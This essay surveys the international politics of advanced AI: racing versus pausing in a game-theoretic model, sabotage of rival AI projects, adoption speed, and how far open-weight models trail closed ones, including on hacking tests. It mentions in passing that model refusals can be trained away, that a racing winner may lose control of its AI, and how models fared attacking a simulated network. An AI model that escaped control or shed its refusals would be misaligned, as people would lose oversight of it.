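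A follower can also catch up by stealing or copying the leader's work. Rendall and colleagues cite the view that espionage could make any lead short-lived. Each theft gains more when the leader is moving faster, since one stolen model may contain the results of years of work. But the thief still needs enough chips to use the model, and a leader who has automated research could use some of that automated labor to improve security. Whether leads grow probably depends on secrecy at least as much as on the speed of research.

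Turning a technological lead into lasting power is harder. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) point out that against a nuclear-armed rival, the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could accept. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish dominance below the nuclear level, for example through cyberattacks that suddenly disable a country's infrastructure, from a "strategic monopoly" that also defeats nuclear deterrence. A monopoly might require sensors that reveal submarines, AI that finds every mobile missile launcher, or a nearly perfect missile defence.

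Even a nearly perfect ability to stop a rival's nuclear weapons may not be enough. If the rival has 500 warheads and the leading state can destroy or intercept 99% of them, five still get through. In the 2025 volume on the AGI race from RAND and Perry World House, a global affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania, the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures such as decoys and extra launchers could protect nuclear deterrents even from a superintelligence. He also points out that brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production. An AI might quickly design an ocean-wide network of sensors, but somebody would have to manufacture and lay it, and the state whose submarines it threatened would be able to see this happening.

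Rendall and colleagues reply that people trying to guess what a superintelligence could do to a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas trying to guess how humans could defeat them. Something can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. This comparison is a fair warning against certainty, but it gives no reason to expect a decisive advantage by 2030, and the time it takes to build things at scale makes one less likely. Patell and Guest consider it far from clear that such an advantage is possible. A foreign government might fear one anyway, especially if AI keeps improving quickly, and a state that merely suspects it will soon lose its deterrent could panic in a crisis.

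### Threatening to disable a rival's project

A state that believes a rival is about to win everything has a strong motive to stop the rival's project. Hendrycks and colleagues build a theory of deterrence on this motive, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. If a rival racing to build superintelligence lost control of its AI, everyone would be in danger, and if it kept control, it could dominate other states. In their theory, each power would therefore threaten to disable any such project, and these threats would deter all of them from starting one.

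The means range from hidden to open:

- spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings;
- stealing model weights, or secretly degrading training so that the finished model disappoints;
- openly attacking data centres and their power supply through computer networks, or deleting code;
- bombing data centres or power plants;
- threatening targets unrelated to AI, or starting a wider war.

The covert steps resemble Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant. Protecting against the more violent steps would be slow and expensive. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal employees would still be a threat, and a rival could sabotage the site during construction.

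Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider this standoff the default situation between AI powers, but they think states must work to maintain it. They want states to agree on what each escalation means, place large data centres far from cities, and promise not to fortify their AI projects, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences so that both superpowers stayed vulnerable. The threat of sabotage would lead to negotiation by giving states leverage to demand inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site follows the rules. They reject a voluntary moratorium because states could not verify it and because armed forces want some of the capabilities it would prohibit, such as hacking.

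Deterrence works badly when nobody can tell whether the other side has crossed the line. A missile launch is visible within minutes, but there may be no particular day when ordinary AI research becomes a bid for superintelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* lists setting escalation thresholds among its "wicked" problems, meaning open-ended ones without a final solution. METR's experience at Anthropic shows how hard this one is. Its staff had the company's cooperation and weeks of access, yet their estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times. A foreign spy agency would have to judge from much less information, and it might attack a harmless project if it set its threshold too low or act too late if it set it too high.

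Another weakness of covert sabotage is that it can delay a project without deterring its developer. Deterrence requires each side to know that the other is ready and able to attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also praise hidden sabotage because training often goes wrong by itself, which gives attackers cover. But a developer who blames a failed training run on faulty software learns nothing about a rival's resolve and tries again.

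Rendall and colleagues also have doubts about the violent methods. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a leader bombing a nuclear-armed country to stop computer research that looks harmless. But they think a leader might still take the risk if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way, and they point out that the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Specialists disagree widely about the odds of preventive conflict. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end of estimates, and RAND's Zachary Burdette and his colleagues at the low end.

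Rival states seem much more likely to sabotage each other by hacking than by bombing, since they already break into each other's networks and usually face only mild penalties when caught. If so, the competition could become very important to intelligence agencies while diplomats and the public see little of it.

### Why promises of restraint are hard to believe

A leading state could try to reassure its rivals instead. Patell and Guest examine how the United States might convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. A promise is credible only if the state making it would lose more than it gained by breaking it. A decisive strategic advantage enormously increases the gain and also reduces the loss, because a state that no longer needs other countries has less reason to care about its reputation with them. Intentions can also change.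 A rival may trust the current president and still worry about the next one, or about how overwhelming power would change either of them.

Expensive gestures don't show that a state is peaceful, because a state with aggressive plans would make the same gestures to avoid an attack while it was still vulnerable. Patell and Guest see more promise in costs that a state recovers only by keeping its word, such as assets placed in escrow. But the amount at stake would have to exceed what the state could gain from world domination.

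A more ambitious idea is to build AI that refuses to help violate another country's sovereignty, whoever asks. Developers could write this into the documents that define how their models should behave. But they can't yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone holding the weights can cheaply train the refusal away. To be reassured, a rival would also have to believe that no secret model lacked the restriction, and that a restricted model would not help design a less restricted successor.

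Reassuring rivals is easier if they are unsure how great a threat they face. In an invented example, Beijing puts the chance that a decisive advantage is possible at 30%, the chance that the United States would then get one at 50%, and the chance that it would use it against China if it did at 40%. The combined risk is 6%. If diplomacy and safeguards lowered only the last figure, to 20%, the risk would halve to 3%, which might be enough to make a preventive war seem unwise. This illustrates why Patell and Guest think imperfect reassurance could help. Rivals may also need reassurance only until they catch up.

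### When stopping beats racing

Critics of a halt to superintelligence usually say that no state would stop, because any state that did would lose to one that carried on. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory to test whether this is true of purely selfish states. In their model, a frontrunner and a laggard each choose to race or to pause. Racing improves a state's chance of getting superintelligence first, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance that the AI escapes control. Pausing removes that danger but slows the state down.

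A state that wins safely scores 1. A state that loses to a safe winner scores 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. When *W* is 1, the loser gets nothing, and when *W* is 0, losing is as good as winning. If anyone loses control of the AI, both states score −*C*. A *C* of 3 therefore means that catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe victory is good. A state's expected score is

*p*[*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + (1 − *p*)[*t*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *t*)*C*]

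where *p* is its chance of winning, *s* is the chance that its own AI stays under control if it wins, and *t* is the same for its rival. Both *s* and *t* are 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

A state's chance of winning depends on the gap in capability, Δ, and on the uncertainty about the technology, σ. When both states race or both pause, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), which is one half if they are evenly matched. Racing against a state that pauses multiplies the odds of winning by e^B, where B = 0.15/σ. If σ is 0.1, this factor is about 4.5, so an evenly matched state that races alone wins 82% of the time.

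Let *P* be a state's chance of winning when both make the same choice. If the rival pauses, pausing is better than racing when

*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15)(1 − e^(−*B*))(1 − *P*) − 1

and if the rival races, pausing is better when

*C* ≥ (0.85*W*/0.15)(e^*B* − 1)(1 − *P*) − 1

For evenly matched states with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. The table gives one state's expected score at three values of *C*.

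| Cost of catastrophe (*C*) | Both pause | It races alone | It pauses alone | Both race | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Both race |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.19 | −0.03 | Both pause, or both race |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Both pause |

When *C* is 1, racing is better for each state whatever its rival does, even though both would be better off if both paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma that critics of a halt have in mind. When *C* is 10, pausing is better whatever the rival does, because racing would mostly add to a state's own danger.

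The middle row is the most relevant to diplomacy. Each state wants to pause if the other pauses and race if the other races, so the outcome depends on trust. In this example, a state should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 48% likely to pause. Inspections that raised its estimate from 40% to 60% would change its best choice from racing to pausing, even if its preferences stayed the same.

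A large lead can destroy this balance. Suppose that *C* is still 3, but one state would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. The leader now does best to pause whatever its rival does, since it will probably win anyway. The laggard does best to race, because its chance of a safe win is small unless it cuts corners. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion". It undermines the hope that a large lead will make the world safer, since the leader's caution gives the laggard a chance to win by racing.

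Stopping becomes easier when winning matters less. If *W* falls to 0.7, the two thresholds for evenly matched states drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. More uncertainty about the technology also makes stopping easier, because cutting corners then raises the odds of winning by less. With *W* back at 1 and σ at 0.2, the thresholds are about 0.8 and 2.2.

The model's assumptions favor a moratorium more than the paper's title suggests. When both states "pause", one of them still ends up with superintelligence that is always safe. This is closer to an agreement to proceed slowly and carefully than to a ban. A real halt might last decades without any winner, and safety research might fail. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their model has only two players and omits repeated decisions and rivalries within each country. They expect additional players to make restraint harder.

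The results also depend heavily on the assumed 15% risk. If a government put the risk at 1%, it would prefer to join a pausing rival only when *C* exceeded 3.8, compared with 1.6 in the original example. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that fear of a rival could lead officials to tolerate even a double-digit risk of losing control. By contrast, during the Manhattan Project, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere at three in a million, or 1/50,000 of the model's 15%.

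States would pause because of the harms they perceive, whatever the actual harms are. Roussel and colleagues argue that perceptions are moving in the right direction, citing the open letters of 2023, a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatened humanity, the Bletchley summit and the government safety institutes that followed. Most of this shows attention to the issue, and none of it required a state to give up an advantage. Two of the co-authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, so they have a reason to interpret the trend optimistically.

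More recent warnings have come from people with a commercial reason to keep developing AI. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that in September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. But a company's scientist cannot commit a government to act, and OpenAI published the appeal alongside an account of how AI was accelerating the company's research.

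### Could racing defeat its own purpose?

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race. A state that starts one may lose it. It may also provoke a war. AI power is much harder to measure than missiles or aircraft are to count, so two governments could each believe they were stronger, particularly if one had secretly broken into the other's networks. A weaker state might also hand nuclear decisions to machines so that it could respond faster, and the Soviet "dead hand" launch system is a precedent for this. Finally, the winner might lose control of its superintelligence, because a race would leave less time for making AI safe and make it harder for competitors to share what they learned.

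Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, makes a similar case in "Unbridled AI competition invites disaster", his contribution to the RAND and Perry World House volume. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in the same book that faster development of AGI could make relations between states more stable. One possible reason is that advanced AI might reduce the misperceptions that lead to war. This could be true of AI that governments understand and trust, but rival governments would first have to get through a period when neither knew what the other's systems could do.

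Rendall and his co-authors also find gaps in Aschenbrenner's plan. He seems to assume that the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack, and could then impose its safety rules on China or disarm it without intolerable losses. An American monopoly might also empower a dictator at home. A lead improves safety only if the government holding it wants to use it for that purpose, and the Trump administration has sought "global AI dominance" with little visible concern for whether superintelligence would do what people intended.

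Supporters of racing can answer that restraint by one side is dangerous too, as the case of subversion shows. If a less careful state will build superintelligence anyway, a more careful one may reduce the risk by building it first. This argument is reasonable if the rival is determined to race, but a state that races against an undecided rival may provoke it into racing too.

China's intentions are therefore crucial, and the evidence that it is racing is mixed. In 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to artificial superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. But Alibaba also earns money from ordinary computing services, and its plans may not be Beijing's. Rendall and his co-authors find that China does not clearly talk or behave, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote the AI policy scholar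 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of a Chinese race "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Still, China could be working on superintelligence in secret, and it might start racing because Americans insist that it already is.

The US government's rhetoric on AI is more competitive than its policy. In 2024 a congressional advisory commission proposed a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Yet his administration has repeatedly loosened export controls and allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Some officials may hope that sales will keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Still, a government convinced that a lead of a few months could decide who rules the world would probably not sell its main rival the hardware to catch up.

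## The argument that states will treat AI as an ordinary matter of power and trade

A government that lets its main rival buy advanced chips may see AI much as earlier governments saw aircraft or telephone networks, as a valuable and sometimes dangerous technology that is one of many things states bargain over. If so, AI would matter a great deal, but states would not organise their relations around its spread or the prospect of a singularity.

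Some people reach this conclusion because they think AI will change societies slowly, as electricity did. Others expect faster change but think states will respond by acting on the same concerns they have always had, such as deterrence, wealth and intelligence gathering. Both groups can accept that AI in general will become a central issue, but they doubt the two stronger claims.

### Why inventions take decades to matter

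In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal" technology, in the same class as electricity and the internet. They mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that its large effects will take decades because societies need that long to learn how to use it.

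Narayanan updated the argument in a July 2026 conference lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?* He describes four stages: researchers improve models, companies turn the models into products, early users find out what each one is good for, and organisations and laws change to suit the products. The last stage is the slowest. Narayanan thinks it has not really started even in software engineering, where people took up AI agents early.

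Electricity is his main precedent. Factory owners first replaced their steam engines with electric generators and kept the belts and gears that carried power around the building, which gained them little. The large gains came when they put power wherever they needed it and rearranged the whole factory around the production line, which also meant hiring and training workers differently. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics.

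Change is even slower where mistakes can kill people. The software company Epic offered hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions in testing relied partly on what doctors already knew. After failures like this, hospitals and regulators want long trials, and armed forces have similar reasons for caution.

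AI models have also become more capable much faster than they have become reliable. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years, and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability matters because a model with 70% accuracy might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, or it might fail unpredictably at any task 30% of the time. An army could use the first model for the tasks it always gets right, but could not safely use the second unsupervised for anything important.

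### How adoption shifts power

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding applies similar reasoning to the rise and fall of great powers. As Wellisz (2024), in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, summarises Ding's book, a country's rise depends on how widely it spreads general-purpose technologies through its economy. Many writers instead assume that a country rises by dominating the newest industries and collecting the profits while others catch up. Germany dominated synthetic dyes before the First World War, but the United States became the larger industrial power by using machine tools and interchangeable parts in one industry after another. In an interview with Wang (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, Ding stresses education and training that widen the pool of people with the relevant skills, because a country needs many competent engineers more than a few brilliant inventors.

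A hypothetical example shows how the second country to get a technology can gain more from it than the first. Suppose the technology raises output by 40% in any workplace that has reorganised around it. Country A invents it and reorganises 2% of its workplaces each year. Country B gets it two years later but reorganises 4% a year. After four years, both have reorganised 8% of their workplaces. After ten years, A has reorganised 20% and raised its output by 8%, while B has reorganised 32% and raised its output by 12.8%.

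In general, if A reorganises *a*% a year, B reorganises *b*% a year and B starts *d* years late, B catches up after *bd*/(*b* − *a*) years. If B's pace were only 2.5% a year, catching up would take ten years instead of four. Being first therefore matters more when two countries adopt at similar speeds, as the United States and China might. It also matters if A can use its early lead to do something B cannot later undo, which is what people who expect a decisive strategic advantage have in mind.

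Ding concluded in 2024 that the United States was better placed than China to spread AI skills through its economy. His theory gives governments little reason to treat superintelligence as a race to be first. But it is a theory about what shifts power, and leaders may believe something else. States can quarrel over a technology long before it makes them richer. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, less than two months before ChatGPT came out, when AI had barely affected productivity.

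### Does the progress of 2026 refute the slow view?

One objection is that AI is already spreading faster than any earlier technology. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) cites a survey in which 40% of American employees used AI at work, twice the share two years earlier. The internet took about five years to reach the level of use that AI reached in two. Anthropic has a commercial interest in AI, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds that AI has spread faster than the internet did in the United States.

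Both comparisons count AI's spread from the release of ChatGPT. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) counts from February 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model that the paper treats as the first usable product. By that measure, 39–45% of American adults were using generative AI at home after five to six years. Internet access reached the same share of households in its fifth year, while personal computers took 22 years and electricity took 26. Counted this way, AI has spread quickly, but the internet spread about as fast.

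Counting users also hides how little many of them use AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimated gain in labour productivity of 0.125–0.875 percentage points. Together, the two ranges imply that AI made people about a quarter more productive while they were using it. These figures are now old, but *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of ChatGPT in companies, also warns against assuming that rapid adoption transforms productivity immediately.

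Use is also uneven. In the United States, reported use ranges from 18% in the information sector to 1.4% in construction and agriculture. More than half of working-age people use AI in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, although neither country leads in building frontier models. In many poorer economies, under 10% do. If Ding is right, these gaps in use could shift power more than the gap between the best American and Chinese models does.

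A better objection is that AI, unlike electricity, could help install itself. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes how future AI might adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve its own deployment problems. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also disputes the idea that advanced AI will spread slowly. An AI agent could rewrite a company's old software or train its staff, but it would have a harder time changing a law or shortening a clinical trial that has to follow thousands of patients for years.

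Events in 2026 have weakened one part of the slow view. In July, Narayanan said that language models seemed nowhere close to the "Eureka moments" of great human science. By the end of autumn, AI had solved several of the most famous open problems in mathematics. He could reply that proofs are easy to check and that he expects AI to do best at tasks with checkable answers. But he clearly underestimated what AI could do at those tasks.

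METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI is also speeding up AI research, though open-ended research may be lagging behind. For *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers, thousands of dollars for computing, and six days. The papers' original authors rejected both attempts. The agents dropped their most ambitious aims within a day and left more than half of their budget for calls to AI models unspent. Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had done the work. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that they are known for one side of this debate.

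Their main reply to news of faster progress is that it does not bear on their theory. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that a new breakthrough should not make anyone doubt their view, just as a disappointing model should not make anyone adopt it, because the delays occur after the laboratory has done its work. This is consistent, but it means that progress in AI models alone can hardly count against them. Other observations could:

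- productivity growth jumps across a whole economy within two or three years of a new model's release, before companies have had time to reorganise;
- hospitals, banks or armies quickly hand high-stakes decisions to general-purpose agents, and the results are good;
- a state gains a clear military advantage from a model that only a few hundred of its people use.

None of these had clearly happened by the end of 2026. The journalist Derek Thompson, who discusses the theory in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), agreed in May that the American economy still looked normal, with average growth and unemployment below 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that recursive self-improvement would make them more likely to be wrong, but even then they expect limits outside the laboratory to prevent a sudden leap to superintelligence.

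### An attacker need not wait

Slow adoption is a much weaker reason not to worry about misuse. A hospital may need ten years to reorganise around AI, but a criminal can use a new model to attack the hospital on the day the model is released. Kapoor and Narayanan concede this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). Their case against making AI proliferation a central concern therefore depends on a separate argument that defenders can keep up with attackers and that restrictions would achieve little.

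Kapoor and Narayanan point to fuzzers, tools that feed huge numbers of unusual inputs into a program to find out what breaks it. For years, fuzzers have been far better than unaided people at finding certain software flaws, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained the most, because they knew their own systems well and could fix what they found. Earlier, though, the spread of computer worms had upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a while, and teenagers could take down leading websites. They expect AI to cause similar trouble, especially for schools, hospitals and power grids.

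They prefer what they call resilience, meaning the ability to withstand and recover from attacks from any source. Governments would pay for security testing, reward people who report software flaws and control access to dangerous biological materials. Nonproliferation, they argue, would delay the spread of advanced AI by only a few months, because rival states can match frontier models and open-weight models are close behind. Enforcing it for longer would mean licensing models and restricting what researchers publish. Even nuclear nonproliferation, which is made easier by the scarcity of enriched uranium, has taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force.

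Resilience is mostly domestic work, so if governments chose it, AI proliferation would occupy health officials and network engineers more than diplomats. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend resilience, but they also explain why governments may not choose it. It needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, which the American government is bad at, while restricting a few companies may require only a presidential order. After a serious attack, officials who have neglected their defences may therefore turn to nonproliferation, which would need other countries' help to work.

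Thompson thinks AI may justify extraordinary measures anyway, because it develops dangerous abilities that even its makers do not foresee. One case from 2026 supports both sides. According to the Institute for Security Studies, the American government temporarily blocked the export of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It then relented for fear of losing its narrow lead to China. Washington was worried enough about proliferation to act, but not enough to risk that lead, so the concern fails the test of priority.

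### Deterrence, wealth and intelligence

States could also take AI seriously without seeing it as a new kind of problem. Pruet and colleagues, whose paper OpenAI published in February 2026, ask how AI would affect things governments already worry about. They thank eighteen people for speaking with them, including the former national security adviser H. R. McMaster and the former navy secretary Richard Danzig. All eighteen held posts at American institutions, and one was OpenAI's chief economist. The interviews are better evidence of how Washington's security establishment thinks than of how states in general will behave. OpenAI also gains if governments conclude they need its help to understand AI.

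Their example for deterrence is the submarine. Nuclear powers keep missiles at sea because an enemy cannot find and destroy them all in a first strike. If AI made research on undersea sensors ten times as fast by 2030, the following decade would bring as much progress as a century at the old rate, while navies would still be taking delivery of submarines ordered decades earlier. This conclusion depends entirely on the assumed tenfold speed-up, but a navy does not need to believe in a singularity to worry that its submarines could be found.

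The economic question is whether computing power will become a resource like oil. If a country with ten times as much computing power could make discoveries decisively faster, others would compete for chips and electricity. But if large models offered little extra, a country that had spent heavily on data centres would have wasted its money. Pruet and his colleagues suggest measuring how much AI output each country can sustain and how quickly it could redirect that capacity in an emergency, much as earlier planners counted steel mills.

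AI could also make secrets harder to keep. A state might use it to work out a rival's plans from scattered public information, or a secret weapon design from the laws of physics alone. States have always tried to learn one another's secrets, and AI would let them do so faster.

The interviewees often named adoption as the decisive factor, as Ding would expect. Danzig compared a military that cannot absorb AI to someone at a feast with their jaw wired shut. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's centre for AI, described decision-makers torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it cannot add four-digit numbers. Officials who hear both may well settle for uses they already understand.

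Whether states keep treating AI as an ordinary matter of power and trade depends on how suddenly it becomes more powerful. If gains are gradual, a lagging state has little reason to attack the leader's data centres, since it would lose more in a war than by waiting. If gains are abrupt, it has the motive for sabotage that Hendrycks and his co-authors describe. Pruet and colleagues consider both possibilities, and a third in which AI becomes extraordinary in a few areas, such as hacking, but not in others. The third fits 2026 best so far. AI has made great advances in mathematics and software, but no state has used them to gain dominance over its rivals.

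Mutual limits on the most advanced AI would be hard to explain as ordinary competition, particularly if the leading state accepted them. A military threat against a rival's AI project would also be hard to explain that way. People who see AI as a familiar problem could reply that states limited missile defences in 1972 for reasons of ordinary deterrence. That would fairly describe the motive, but fear of where AI was heading would by then have become a reason for treaties or war, so the third claim would in effect be true.

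### Could rivalry keep the peace?

Competition over AI might even make war less likely. The Institute for Security Studies, an African research organisation, says China is about seven months behind the United States, with a 2.7% difference in model performance, and calls this parity. It argues that any agreement on AI probably requires parity. It cites the history of nuclear weapons, which a state used only when it alone had them, and says fear of mutual destruction later led both superpowers to agree on rules against proliferation.

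Nuclear deterrence did not require equal arsenals. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States still had several times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union, but the prospect of unbearable retaliation held both sides back. It is unclear what the equivalent would be for AI, where a state that falls behind may have no comparable way to retaliate. Nuclear deterrence also did not prevent conventional wars, such as those in Vietnam and Afghanistan. And a seven-month gap is small only if AI advances at a moderate pace.

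In the institute's worst scenario for the years to 2050, which it calls World@War, a string of conflicts starts in the Middle East or elsewhere and eventually moves from the physical battlefield to AI and cyberspace. American alliances fall apart, and China's economy ends up 60% larger than that of the United States at market exchange rates, compared with 22% in the standard forecast. Military spending rises, and African incomes per person stagnate or fall. The institute admits that the scenario does not properly account for AI outside human control. Even on the scenario's own assumptions, states still go to war, though the way they fight changes.

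The hopeful part of the argument partly supports the forecast, because if parity led Washington and Beijing to build a system like the one for nuclear weapons, AI proliferation would have become a central issue.

### Why AI has to wait its turn

Leaders have limited time, and they must divide it between AI and problems that are already doing damage. When the American and Chinese presidents meet, they may have only a few hours to discuss wars, tariffs, energy, Taiwan and AI, as they did in 2026. Each of the older subjects involves deadlines, interest groups and often recent deaths. The worst dangers of AI still lie in the future, so putting off discussion of them for one more meeting seems harmless.

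Governments also tend to assign new problems to existing offices. A trade ministry handles the sale of chips, a defence ministry buys drones, a cyber agency deals with AI-assisted hacking and an energy ministry finds power for data centres. Each office treats AI as a new version of its usual work. AI can then take up much of a government's time without anyone putting its spread, or the loss of control over it, at the centre of foreign policy. Pruet and colleagues complain that there are no coherent programmes or organisations to coordinate the response.

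RAND divides competition over AI into five races: to develop AGI, to gain military benefits, to adopt AI across the economy, to dominate the global market and to manage large-scale risks. Three of the five would make sense for almost any important technology. Much official language also treats AI as an ordinary matter of power and trade. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, cites Vice President J. D. Vance, who said in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Three months later, the American government scrapped a Biden-era rule that would have limited exports of advanced chips to much of the world, arguing that the rule would have stifled innovation.

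Computer security has already followed this course. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping made theft by hackers a leading subject of their summit and agreed that their governments would not steal trade secrets to help their companies. The issue persisted, but specialists took over most of the work on it, and it became one of many issues between the two countries. AI proliferation could easily follow the same course.

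A crowded agenda can also change suddenly. The political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner found that most parts of the American budget change little in most years, while a few change enormously, often because officials finally have to confront a problem they had been ignoring. Before September 2001, existing offices dealt with terrorism alongside their other work. Within about a year, Congress had voted to combine 22 agencies into a new department, and the United States was reorganising much of its foreign policy around terrorism. The Institute for Security Studies suspects that effective AI governance, too, may come only after a major crisis.

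Faster progress in AI makes this more likely, because dangerous abilities can arrive before existing government offices have learned to handle the previous ones. Pruet and colleagues note that much of the argument over timing is now between two years and ten, both short compared with the time institutions take to change. They warn that uncertainty may have produced a "false stability", in which governments do little because costly preparations seem premature. The fact that governments now treat AI as one issue among many is therefore weak evidence that they will continue to do so. To show that leaders had already made AI a higher priority, a president would have to give up a demand on tariffs or Taiwan in exchange for limits on AI, without a disaster forcing the choice.

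## How fast powerful AI is actually spreading

Whether governments can keep treating AI as one issue among many depends partly on how soon its dangerous abilities spread beyond the companies that first develop them. Several groups have found that the best open-weight models trail the best closed models, whose weights are kept private, by roughly four to eight months. Computing power has spread much less, and the companies that train models near the frontier are still mostly American, with several Chinese companies trailing them.

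### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI estimates that between January and late May 2026 the best open-weight models were four months behind closed models on average. It compares models by their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model available and finds the last date on which no closed model was clearly better. The lag for that day is the time since that date.

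The result depends on what "clearly better" means. The scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculates them many times from random samples of the test results. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations, so a model that is probably a little worse can still count as level. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months.

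For example, Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6, when the best closed models scored almost 158. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had already scored 153.5 the previous November, so on the stricter test Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. Over the whole period the average gap was 8 points, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart.

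Epoch AI gives two more reasons why four months may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on tests with unpublished questions, perhaps because their developers tune them to the published ones. The index also leaves out models that the leading companies have built but not released.

In May the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated from its own tests that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. In July CAISI found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a lag of six months.

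The lag is different for hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute tested models on 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need ten years' experience. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. The institute also had models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step task that would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. The simulated network had no defenders trying to stop the attack, so this result is weak evidence of how the models would do against well-protected targets.

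| Tested by | Models | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | General | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General | 6 months |
| AISI | Open-weight models, January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
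| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) gives a later estimate of the hacking lag and covers GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. It uses different tests from the British institute's, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened again. The general lag has changed little since 2024. Epoch AI's average rose from three months to four, which is less than the difference between its two ways of counting.

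Powerful AI can spread quickly even if open-weight models stay six months behind the best closed ones. When closed models improve quickly, open-weight models have to improve just as quickly to maintain that gap, and what the best closed models could do in spring is available for download by autumn. Open-weight models are also cheap to use. One attempt at the British institute's simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

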